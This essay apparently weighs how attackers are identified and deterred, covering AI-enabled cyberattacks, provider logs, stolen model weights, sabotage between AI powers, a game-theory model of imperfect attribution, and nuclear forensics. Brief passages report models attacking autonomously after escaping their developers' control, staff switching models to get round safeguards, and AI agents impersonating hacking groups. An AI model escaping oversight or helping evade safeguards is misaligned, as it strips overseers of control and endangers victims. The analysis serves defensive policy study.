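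In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the user's risk score. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. An investigator who sees a wide range of techniques can therefore no longer assume that an experienced team was responsible.

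The study shows that a provider can observe attackers' methods in detail, but not that it can identify the attackers. Guru and colleagues anonymised the data and published no figures on who held the accounts, where they lived or whom they worked for. The 832 accounts may not represent 832 people, since one person can open several accounts and several people can share one. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which the company had enough detail to classify the activity, so the sample was not random, and it excludes attackers the company never noticed.

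Testing whether provider records help deterrence would require Anthropic to publish how many of the accounts it linked to a real person, how many it referred to the authorities, and how many referrals led to an arrest or sanctions. Attackers' expectations also matter, because a hacker who expects only to lose an account, and can buy another the same day, has little reason to stop.

### Models without a watching provider

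An attacker can avoid these records by choosing a different model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. In Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, Teddy Nemeroff argued that the campaign came to light and ended only because the hackers had used a proprietary model, which let Anthropic see their activity and cut them off. He expected attackers to switch to open models as those improve, to escape this oversight.

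"Only" may be too strong, since the hackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools, which some victims might have noticed on their own networks. But each victim would have seen only its own intrusion. Anthropic could connect the attacks because they came through its service.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026), by Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, extends the argument to Chinese models. Lee contends that attacks using these models are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind them, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal misuse. He thinks AI could change who can "see" the attacker. After AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the security firm that described the attack could not tell which model the agents had used.

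If an attacker uses a Chinese developer's own service, the company may well have logs, but a foreign victim would need the company or the Chinese government to share them. Pressure on the government might help in that case, but it wouldn't if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private hardware, because the developer would have no logs.

Other evidence Lee cites suggests that investigators can manage without a provider's help. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. It knew which groups they were and which models they used, although no developer had reported them. Lee adds that in August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by a Chinese contractor that had worked for the country's security ministry and army. Both cases fit Rid and Buchanan's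 view that investigators draw on many sources. The loss of provider records hinders investigators most when a lone attacker is new and has left no trail from earlier attacks.

### Few providers and many private records

Supporters of restricted access can reply that provider records are useful only while there are few providers. Attackers sometimes divide their work between models, so one company's records may not be enough. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps whose operators used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest short replies and a third to make pictures, and it gave the relevant details to the other providers. A few companies can share information this way and agree on what to record, but an agreement becomes harder to reach and enforce as the number of companies grows.

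More providers also make it easier to find a careless one. When Z.ai wanted to copy the hacking skills of American models, it first tried Anthropic's Fable. The safeguards got in its way, so its staff switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company, which they judged less protected. An attacker who wanted to avoid surveillance could make the same choice.

Keeping attackers on services with records is a good reason to limit the number of providers, but it is separate from the argument for a short list of suspects. If five governments each held a private copy of a model and kept its logs secret, the list would be short but the victim would have no logs to search. Restricting a model to a few companies with many customers leaves a long list, but attackers have to use services that keep records until an open model can do the same job.

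Those services also keep records of everyone else. People give AI models medical questions, business plans and passwords, and a company that searches for attackers has to examine some innocent conversations. Anthropic found that several Chinese developers had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude. The conversations included names and email addresses, login details for a Russian government database, and surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu. Some of the customers did not know that an American company was receiving this material.

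Mistaken bans are another drawback. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all kinds. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3 per cent of those appealed. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since most banned users did not appeal. Security researchers are at particular risk of being banned by mistake because their legitimate work can look like an attack. Anthropic asks some of them to join a verification programme, where they give up some privacy in return for access.

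Companies face a similar trade-off in deciding how long to keep their logs. A victim may discover an intrusion months later, when a provider that deletes its logs quickly can no longer help. Keeping logs for years can help more victims, but it also means the provider holds more private conversations that a hacker could steal or a repressive government could demand.

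## The case that a short list of suspects can mislead the victim

A short list of suspects helps a victim only if the attacker is on it. A victim that believes only five actors could have blacked out its power grid will investigate those five, and a sixth that has secretly acquired the capability may escape notice. The sixth can also leave clues that point to one of the five. Most known holders of a dangerous AI capability would be governments or large companies in the United States and China, so retaliation against the wrong one could start a war between great powers.

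Imitation also limits how much investigators can learn from clues. Suppose that five known holders each have a 19 per cent chance of being guilty, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that an unknown attacker did it while copying the methods of one holder, A. Investigators then find signs of A's methods, which are 100 times more likely to turn up if A or its imitator is guilty than if one of the other four is. Investigators who consider only the five holders will be 96 per cent confident that A is guilty, when the correct figure is 77 per cent. More clues of the same kind cannot raise that figure above 79 per cent, because a good imitator would leave them too. To be more confident than that, investigators need evidence the imitator cannot fake, such as an intercepted order.

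This mistake comes from treating the list as complete, so a longer list would not prevent it. Officials may be more tempted to make it with five names than with ten thousand, but that is a guess.

### Stolen models

An actor can join the list secretly by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, public case of such a theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had happened, because a thief would want to keep the theft secret and the company might not notice. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think it very likely that China could steal a model if it wanted to.

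After an attack with a stolen model, investigators have to establish who stole it as well as who used it. If they don't know about the theft, any trace that identifies the model will lead them to its developer and the developer's customers. The developer will find no record of the attack in its logs. That might mean someone ran a stolen copy, but a guilty developer would also report finding no record.

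A thief who is missing from the list may also be more dangerous than the suspects on it, because the thief can run the stolen model without the developer's safeguards and, unlike the developer, has no customers or reputation to lose.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, are more optimistic about identifying the thieves. They say the US government can generally trace major cyber operations, often to a specific group, but finds it harder to prove its case in public. American intelligence might therefore know that a foreign state had joined the list of suspects while other victims did not. Gekker and colleagues also point out that the United States has never said how it would respond to the theft of a model, so a thief may expect to go unpunished even if the government identifies it.

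A model from a company on the list can also attack without anyone at the company ordering it. When the AI platform Hugging Face reported an autonomous attack in July 2026, OpenAI took days to reveal that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Sabotage between AI powers

Attribution also matters when AI projects are the targets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to sabotage any rival that seems close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to disrupt its project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

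Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China could sabotage American AI in ways that would be hard to trace, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables, damage its connection to the grid or blow it up. Delaney's estimates imply about a 40 per cent chance that China will set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage of some kind, though these are personal judgements. The essay focuses mainly on the United States and China, but adds that Russia may have more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If American officials thought only of China as a rival in AI, Russia could expect them to blame China for a Russian attack.

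Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would be less stable than nuclear deterrence, partly because advanced AI could mimic another country's coding style and operating habits, making attacks harder to attribute. Balassone and colleagues tested a similar idea by setting up AI agents to behave like five known hacking groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. They argue that if such agents reproduce a group's methods faithfully, impersonating that group takes no special skill. They also expect the groups' methods to converge. That would make imitation less useful, because a victim who can't tell the groups apart has no reason to blame a particular one.

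States could also use AI agents as proxies. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that a government could place agents around the world with little to link them to it, or hijack agents that belong to other people. An investigator who traced an attack to a hijacked agent would find an owner who knew nothing about the attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes. A victim could identify the attacker more easily after a missile strike than after covert sabotage, but the strike would be far more likely to start a war.

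### A war that a third party provokes

An attacker may want the victim to blame someone else, both to avoid punishment and to start a war between the two. Strategists call a war that a third party sets off in this way a catalytic war. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* describes a false news story from 2016, which reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan had them too. The Israeli defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. The minister's reply was far less serious than a missile launch, but it shows that a fabricated threat can draw an official reaction before anyone checks it.

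The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* imagines a more serious sequence. Iranian operatives steal the plans of an American fighter jet, routing the theft through a Chinese server and using North Korean coding techniques. The United States blames China and paralyses its military networks for a week. China knows it is innocent, so it takes the accusation for a pretext and causes blackouts around Washington that kill several people. The president then orders a missile strike that kills two dozen Chinese programmers. Iran may only have wanted the plans, but a country that wanted a war between China and the United States could do the same thing.

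The scenario assumes that both governments keep escalating and neither convinces the other that it is mistaken. Generous and colleagues worry that AI would make this more likely, because AI-enabled hostile acts short of open conflict could turn a small crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps.

### A model with several attackers

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to analyze how potential attackers affect one another when the victim cannot be sure who is responsible. Its two-stage model has one defender and *n* potential attackers.

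In the first stage, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. The probability that one does is γ, and each attacker is equally likely to be chosen. That attacker then decides whether to attack.

In the second stage, the defender receives a signal, which stands for all the defender's evidence, such as which systems the attack hit, which servers it came from and how the code was written. One possible signal is the null signal, which means everything looks normal. The defender then decides whom to punish, if anyone.

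An attacker gains *x* from an attack and loses 1 if punished. The defender loses *K* if attacked. Punishing the culprit gives the defender a benefit *y*, perhaps because it stops the attack or satisfies the public. Punishing an innocent actor gives the defender *y* − 1, which is a loss because *y* is always less than 1. *K* is larger than *y*, so the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer one and punish the culprit. Each side knows its own *x* or *y*, but only the probability distribution of the others' values.

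The defender's belief that attacker *i* is guilty depends on the evidence and on how often it expects each attacker to strike. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that *i* attacks when it has the opportunity, and πᵢ(*s*) the chance that its attack produces signal *s*. Let π₀(*s*) be the chance that *s* appears when nobody has attacked. After signal *s*, the defender's belief is

βᵢ(*s*) = γ*p*ᵢπᵢ(*s*) ÷ [γ Σⱼ *p*ⱼπⱼ(*s*) + (*n* − γ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ) π₀(*s*)]

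The top line measures how often *i*'s attacks produce the signal. The bottom line adds up every way the signal can arise: attacks by *i*, attacks by the others, and no attack at all.

The defender punishes *i* if the benefit exceeds the risk of hitting an innocent party:

*y*ᵢ > 1 − βᵢ(*s*)

With a *y* of 0.25, for example, it must be more than 75 per cent sure. The attacker also has a cutoff. Let *r*ᵢ(*s*) be the chance that the defender punishes *i* after signal *s*. Attacker *i* attacks if

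*x*ᵢ > Σₛ [πᵢ(*s*) − π₀(*s*)] *r*ᵢ(*s*)

The right-hand side is how much attacking raises the attacker's chance of punishment. It corresponds to *p* − *q* in the deterrence condition near the start, with the attacker's loss from punishment set to 1.

Now suppose one attacker starts to attack more often. After any signal of an attack, the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less, so it punishes the others less often. The others then have less to fear and attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues prove that if any attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and in general they all attack more. A government can't deter its adversaries one at a time, because failing to deter one makes the others harder to deter.

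The increase has a limit. Suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it strikes compared with the others, so if all of them doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

The model also shows why a defender should not drop its less aggressive adversaries from the list. If the defender blamed every attack on the most aggressive adversary, a milder one could attack without being punished. Baliga and colleagues criticize the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy on these grounds, because it concentrated on China and Russia. They think that focus encourages other countries to attack, which in turn makes China and Russia less suspect.

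### Three kinds of error

The defender can make three mistakes. A false alarm means seeing signs of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate an attack. A missed attack is one the defender sees no sign of. For months, Iranian engineers blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts and incompetence. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker, as American investigators did in 1998 when they initially attributed the work of three teenagers to Iraq.

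Reducing one kind of error can increase another. In an example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces two potential attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia. It is equally likely that only Israel has an opportunity to attack, that only Saudi Arabia does, or that neither does.

| What happened | Null signal | Signal 1 (mainly Israel) | Signal 2 (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
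| Israeli attack, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, with better detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An attack is worth 1 to Israel with probability 4/5 and 1/2 with probability 1/5. To Saudi Arabia, it is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1/4. Iran's benefit from punishing the right country is 1/4, so it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that a country attacked before punishing it.

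At first, Israel and Saudi Arabia attack only when the attack is worth 1, so Israel uses 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia uses half. After signal 1, Iran is 16/21, or 76 per cent, sure that Israel did it, just sure enough to retaliate. After signal 2, Iran is certain that Saudi Arabia did it. Israel faces punishment for 2/3 of its attacks and Saudi Arabia for 1/3 of its own, so neither attacks when an attack is worth less.

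Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack. But the attacks it used to miss now produce signal 2, which used to prove Saudi guilt. At the old rates of attack, that signal would make Iran 62 per cent sure of Israel's guilt and 38 per cent sure of Saudi Arabia's, so it would punish neither. Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment and attacks at every opportunity. Some of these extra attacks produce signal 1, so Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt after that signal also falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops punishing Israel too, and Israel attacks at every opportunity.

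Both probabilities of attack have risen to 1, from 4/5 and 1/2. Including the times when neither country has an opportunity to attack, the chance of an attack rises from 43 to 67 per cent. Baliga and colleagues chose the numbers so that Iran would start only just above its threshold, and a country further above its threshold might have gained from the same improvement. The example proves that better detection can make attacks more likely, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

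### A clue that backfires

Better evidence can also weaken deterrence when there is only one suspect. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States is unsure whether North Korea has attacked it. Suspicious activity appears on North Korean servers with probability 3/4 if North Korea attacks, and with probability 1/4, as a false alarm, if it doesn't. An attack is worth 1/3 to North Korea, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure.

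In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. When the United States sees the activity, it is therefore 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked, and it retaliates two-thirds of the time. Attacking raises North Korea's chance of punishment by (3/4 − 1/4) × 2/3 = 1/3, which equals its gain from attacking.

American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. It appears in a quarter of North Korean attacks and proves North Korea's guilt. Another half of the attacks still produce only the suspicious activity, and the analysts miss the remaining quarter as before. When the activity appears without the snippet, they now think a false alarm more likely, because a real attack might have contained the code. If North Korea kept attacking a quarter of the time, their confidence in such cases would fall to 40 per cent and they would never retaliate without the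 snippet. Only a quarter of attacks would then be punished, which is too few to deter a gain of 1/3.

North Korea therefore attacks more often, until the activity alone again makes the United States 50 per cent sure, which happens when North Korea attacks a third of the time. The United States now always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but retaliates in only a third of the other suspicious cases, down from two-thirds.

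Nobody could misidentify the attacker in this example, since there was only one suspect. But even a list of one leaves the victim uncertain about whether an attack took place.

### Improvements that always help

Baliga and colleagues identify several changes that never weaken deterrence in their model. The defender can reduce false alarms, which makes every sign of an attack more convincing. It can also detect more attacks, as long as the new evidence never leads it to punish the wrong party. If the Israeli attacks that Iran used to miss had produced signal 1 instead of signal 2, neither country would have attacked more. Better detection also helps if it leaves the accuracy of identification unchanged.

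More surprisingly, the defender may benefit from missing an attack, even though it still suffers the damage. If an attack by one actor produces evidence too weak to justify punishing that actor, the evidence does not deter it. It only makes the same evidence less convincing when another actor's attack produces it.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it, because the defender may use the milder weapon whenever it is unsure who attacked. This result leaves out some drawbacks of severe threats. For instance, Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

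### Who gets imitated

Baliga and colleagues study false flags in a model where one attacker can disguise its attacks as someone else's. That attacker prefers to imitate actors that attack often, because the defender already suspects them. This fits Russia's decision to disguise its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics as North Korea's.

The attacker also prefers to imitate actors whose own attacks are easy to detect and trace. When the evidence points to such an actor, that actor is usually guilty, so the defender has little reason to consider anyone else.

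This suggests a weakness in restricted access, though Baliga and colleagues don't discuss AI. If five holders of a dangerous model keep good records and each has a recognisable way of working, their own attacks will be easy to identify, which makes them attractive for another attacker to imitate. But if the victim trusts those records, they could clear a holder whose model was idle during the attack, since an attacker who can copy a holder's coding style may not be able to alter the holder's logs.

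Fear of false flags can also protect the guilty, because a country with a reputation for hacking can claim that somebody else is exploiting that reputation. In the early 2000s, hackers stole plans and data from American military networks in a series of intrusions later known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians, or another country trying to frame China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) cites this uncertainty as the reason the United States didn't retaliate.

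### Committing to a response in advance

Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that commits to its response in advance, rather than choosing it after seeing the evidence. It could do this through a military doctrine that penalises commanders who ignore it, for example. In their model, commitment never makes any attacker strike more often, and it generally makes all of them strike less. After at least some signals, the defender threatens to retaliate more than it would otherwise want to, which deters attacks.

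But the best policy can also mean retaliating less after weak evidence. In an example with one attacker and two warning signals, the strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, and the weak signal is equally likely either way. If the defender can't commit to a policy in advance, the attacker strikes at every opportunity, and the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. The defender retaliates after the weak signal only because attacks are so common. Doing so doesn't deter the attacker, because attacking doesn't make that signal more likely.

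If the defender can commit to a response in advance, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. The attacker then holds back unless it has a lot to gain. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of the weak signals are false alarms, which gives the defender another reason to ignore them.

Baliga and colleagues therefore reject proposals to punish a government for every cyberattack that comes from its territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and such a rule would let outsiders choose whom the victim punishes. They also advise directing the toughest threats at the adversaries most likely to be deterred, who may not be the most aggressive. A country is easier to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute or if it is vulnerable to retaliation. Deterring it also makes other countries' attacks easier to attribute, because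 the victim has one less likely culprit to consider.

### What the model implies about diffusion

Baliga and colleagues hold the number of attackers fixed, so the effect of a capability spreading has to be inferred from their model. An actor without the means to attack is like an attacker that never wants to. If it acquires the means, the effect on everyone else is the same as if it had become more aggressive. The spread of a capability should therefore embolden the actors who already had it.

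Suppose that Iran has its original evidence and Saudi Arabia cannot attack. Signal 1 then proves Israel's guilt and Iran always retaliates, so Israel uses only 4/5 of its opportunities to attack. Saudi Arabia then acquires the means to attack. An attack is always worth 1 to it, and it attacks whenever it can. Signal 1 no longer makes Iran more than 75 per cent sure of Israel's guilt, so Iran stops punishing Israel, and Israel attacks at every opportunity too. This supports the case for a short list of suspects, but the effect would disappear if Iran could always distinguish a Saudi attack from an Israeli one.

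But the model can also support the view that the quality of evidence matters more than the number of suspects. Suppose that there are no false alarms and that all *n* attackers strike equally often. Investigators name the right attacker with probability *a*, and their mistakes fall evenly on the other *n* − 1. When the evidence names a particular suspect, the chance that it is guilty is

*a* ÷ [*a* + (*n* − 1) × (1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1)] = *a*

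If investigators are right 80 per cent of the time, the victim can be 80 per cent confident in the investigators' answer, whether there are five suspects or ten thousand.

This is consistent with the suspect-pool calculation, in which confidence fell sharply as the pool grew, because that calculation fixed the likelihood ratio of the evidence, while this one fixes the investigators' accuracy. To be right 80 per cent of the time, investigators need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 if there are five suspects, but almost 40,000 if there are ten thousand.

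The number of suspects therefore matters only if investigators make more mistakes as it grows, which depends on the kind of evidence they have. Adding suspects makes investigators less accurate if they rely on clues that many innocent suspects share, such as tools or working hours, but hardly affects their accuracy if they have an intercepted order that names the attacker.

### Bluffing and other limits of the model

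Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers know how much punishment would hurt them. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) drops that assumption. A government that demonstrates a cyber weapon may make it useless, because its rivals can then fix the flaw the weapon exploits. The government can describe its strength instead, but nobody can check whether the description is true.

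An earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), sets out the reasoning with a single attacker and a defender that may be strong or weak. The defender cannot be sure whether the attacker has struck. It can't always tell the truth about its strength, because if the attacker believed its claims, the defender would have a reason to lie. In some cases it can reduce attacks by mixing truth and bluff, which still conveys some information. In others it gains by drawing more attacks, because fewer of its retaliations are then mistakes and its claims can draw the attacks when it is better able to defend itself and hit back.

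Gekker and colleagues want the United States to publicly threaten consequences for stealing or sabotaging AI models, but thieves would discount a threat that the government could make just as easily if it were bluffing. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, commitment works because attackers know that the defender will follow through, and an announcement alone does not give them that knowledge.

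The model also assumes that the victim wants to punish anyone it is certain is guilty. Better attribution would do nothing to deter a nuclear power that the victim was afraid to punish.

The model also leaves out attacks meant to provoke a war between other countries, since its attackers care only about their own gains and punishment. A state that wanted the United States and China to fight would benefit from American retaliation against China, so a stronger American threat to retaliate could encourage it to attack. The model ends after the defender's response, but in reality an innocent country may strike back. Baliga and colleagues suggest that this could spread a conflict, but that retaliation could sometimes stop because a victim cannot identify its attacker.

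Finally, the defender in the model knows who all the potential attackers are and how often each is likely to attack. A real victim may not know that someone has stolen an AI model. If the victim assigns an actor zero probability of guilt, no evidence can raise that probability, and the actor can attack without fear of punishment.

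## Nuclear forensics and the deterrence of anonymous nuclear attack

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so if a short list of suspects were enough to identify an attacker, a nuclear attack would be among the easiest to attribute. Nobody has carried out an anonymous nuclear attack, so the evidence on attribution comes from seized material, laboratory exercises and the record of ordinary terrorism.

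### How investigators trace nuclear material

Nuclear forensics means inferring the origin of nuclear material or a nuclear device from its physical and chemical properties. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 assessment for the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains the main methods.

Laboratories measure isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. A reactor makes plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons. The main product is plutonium-239, but the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of this plutonium turns into heavier isotopes. The proportions of the isotopes indicate how long the fuel was in the reactor and, to some extent, what type of reactor it was. The presence of uranium-236 shows that uranium has already been through a reactor. A country that enriched such uranium probably had a plutonium programme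 as well, which narrows the search.

Impurities can reveal how a factory worked. Gallium suggests the manufacturer was stabilising plutonium metal, and certain solvents suggest a plant extracted plutonium from used fuel. Traces of iron and chromium may come from stainless steel tools. The dimensions of a fuel pellet can also point to a particular type of reactor.

Investigators cannot know in advance which clue will help. *Nuclear Forensics* (Chichester, 2024), a set of slides from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an exercise in which laboratories from 19 countries examined two batches of uranium pellets. The manufacturer had made both batches from the same ingredients but with different processing. The isotopes were too similar to tell the batches apart, but the impurities and physical structure distinguished them.

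### Dating plutonium

Radioactive decay provides a clock. When a plant purifies plutonium, it removes almost everything else. From then on, plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *United States of Americium*. If *R* is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, then after *t* years

*R* = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

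Solving for *t* gives

*t* = 14.3 × log₂(1 + *R*)

A laboratory that measures a ratio of 0.27 can calculate that the last purification took place 14.3 × log₂(1.27) = 4.9 years ago. The formula ignores the decay of americium, which is so slow that including it would add only about a week.

In *How Old Is It?*, Fitzgerald and Inn used this method to date a 38-year-old reference sample to within two weeks of its documented purification. But the calculated age is correct only if the plant removed all the americium during purification. American weapons-grade plutonium often looks older than it is, apparently because some americium was left in. If the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 had started at 0.05, a measured ratio of 0.27 would mean an age of 3.9 years rather than 4.9. Laboratories can check for this error by also dating the sample from other decay products, such as the uranium that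 several plutonium isotopes decay into.

Evidence that plutonium was last purified five years ago would help to clear a country that stopped purifying plutonium twenty years ago, but it could not distinguish between two countries that were both purifying it five years ago.

### After an explosion

A nuclear explosion destroys many of these clues. No pellets or packaging survive, so investigators have to rely largely on isotopes.

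The crater is too radioactive to enter at first, so teams collect debris from the fallout downwind and, using aircraft, from the drifting cloud. A sample containing a billionth of the explosion's fission products, a few hundred nanograms, is enough for the analysis. But some elements condense sooner than others, so debris from the ground and debris from the cloud contain different mixtures, and the laboratories need several samples to reconstruct the original mixture. Weapons scientists then use computer models to work out what kind of device would have left such debris. Depending on what they find, the chemists may need to make more measurements.

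The 2008 assessment gave these approximate times:

| Question | Seized material | After an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Is it nuclear? | On the spot | An hour or less |
| Uranium or plutonium? | On the spot | Hours to days |
| Which isotopes? | A few days | Several days after samples arrive |
| How old is it, and how did someone make it? | A week to a month | A week to months |
| What was the design? | – | Weeks to months |

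Early forensic findings do little to narrow the list of suspects. In 2008, seven countries had tested plutonium bombs and six others had enough civilian plutonium to make one. More than 40 had enough highly enriched uranium, the other material that can fuel a bomb.

### Without samples from the producer

Physicists can predict the characteristics of plutonium from a given type of reactor, but several countries have used similar reactors. The American Physical Society and AAAS group modelled three designs. It could recognise plutonium from the gas-cooled type that Britain and North Korea used, but it could not distinguish between plutonium from the other two. One was the type that the United States built at Hanford and that Russia and China reportedly copied almost exactly. The other was the heavy-water type that India and Pakistan used. An investigation that relied on these models alone might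 therefore leave five nuclear-armed states as possible sources.

A sample from the suspected producer is more likely to establish where the material came from, because each plant operates differently. Samples matter even more for uranium. Enrichment usually erases the small differences between ores from different mines, and the finished material may not show whether the producer used centrifuges or the older method of gaseous diffusion.

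Several governments keep libraries of samples, but a country that makes bomb material in secret is unlikely to contribute. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), a review that Congress ordered, called a complete worldwide collection "impossible and unnecessary". It proposed that American laboratories and intelligence agencies study more foreign material together, partly to help scientists make better predictions about material they had never seen. If debris matches nothing in an incomplete library, investigators can still rule out the countries in it, but they won't know where the material came from.

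### The state of the capability

American governments have supported this work unevenly. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Forensics* (2010) called the country's capability substantial but "fragile, under resourced, and, in some respects, deteriorating". The country's laboratories depended on a shrinking nuclear weapons programme for staff and buildings, and many of their experts were close to retirement. In exercises, the laboratories had inferred the main features of several bomb designs, but they had advance notice and fairly good data.

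The 2021 review found that the capability had improved, especially until 2016. Two government departments then cut their funding, and the programme was still short of resources in most areas. In January 2021 a presidential memorandum adopted many of the review's recommendations.

The reviewers also described a conflict between speed and accuracy. The president would want an answer quickly, but police and intelligence officers warned that careful procedures matter most when the stakes are highest. A mistake could lead to war against the wrong party. The reviewers believed that forensics helped deter attacks but conceded that nobody could measure how much. They did not examine intelligence or police work, which they thought might matter at least as much for identifying the attacker.

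### The record of ordinary terrorism

Lieber and Press (2013) went further in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, arguing that attribution doesn't depend on nuclear forensics at all. They examined the fear that a government might secretly give terrorists a bomb, a fear that had helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They reasoned that a government would do this only if it expected to remain anonymous, since a government that didn't mind retaliation could attack directly. They therefore asked how often investigators identify the group behind a terrorist attack, and whether investigators could then identify the group's sponsor.

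Lieber and Press had no nuclear attacks to study, so they used a database of ordinary terrorism. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* says the database covers more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008. They compared the number of deaths in each attack with whether anyone had identified the perpetrators. The identification rate was about 40 per cent for attacks that killed fewer than five people and 73 per cent for those that killed more than 100, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on a major ally's territory, it was 97 per cent, or 36 out of 37.

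With only 37 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent, which is still high. The reason for the pattern is less certain. Lieber and Press credit the greater effort governments make after a deadly attack. Large attacks may also be more likely to come from established groups, and some groups announce their attacks. A state that wanted to stay anonymous would look for a group that kept quiet. In *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of the article, Press told a reader that the United States had firmly attributed the 11 September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

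Lieber and Press argued that a terrorist group could be traced to its state sponsor because there are few possible sponsors. A government would trust a bomb only to an experienced group that it had worked with for years. Few terrorist groups have a state sponsor, and those that do usually have only one. Of the states that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make a bomb.

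The small number of nuclear states therefore matters only in the second step. Investigators identified the terrorists even though many groups could have planted a bomb or fired on a crowd. The Belfer Center policy brief *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, by the same authors, attributes this success to intercepted phone calls, surveillance of computers, informants, routine police work and tips from allies.

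Even the second step depends less on the number of nuclear states than it seems to. Lieber and Press think that Iran would never trust its survival to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, and that Pakistan would never trust its survival to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. So if Iran had the bomb as well as Pakistan, a victim that traced an attack to Hezbollah would still have good reason to suspect Iran first. This partly answers Rosen's worry that retaliation could become impossible as more Islamic states acquired the bomb.

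But a list of sponsors may leave out a state that would sell a bomb. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* describes North Korea as the one state that might sell terrorists a weapon or nuclear technology. Such a seller would not need a long relationship with the buyer, so identifying the terrorists would reveal much less about who had supplied them.

### Objections and replies

Ordinary terrorism may be a poor guide to nuclear terrorism. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, sided with Lieber and Press on this point, because terrorists can get ordinary weapons from many places but nuclear material from very few. But a nuclear attack could also be harder to attribute than an ordinary one, because the explosion could destroy much of the evidence and a government whose survival depended on secrecy would take more care than most of the attackers in the database. Leah's reservation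 was that the material might come from an individual rather than a state. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, for instance, ran a network that sold nuclear technology abroad.

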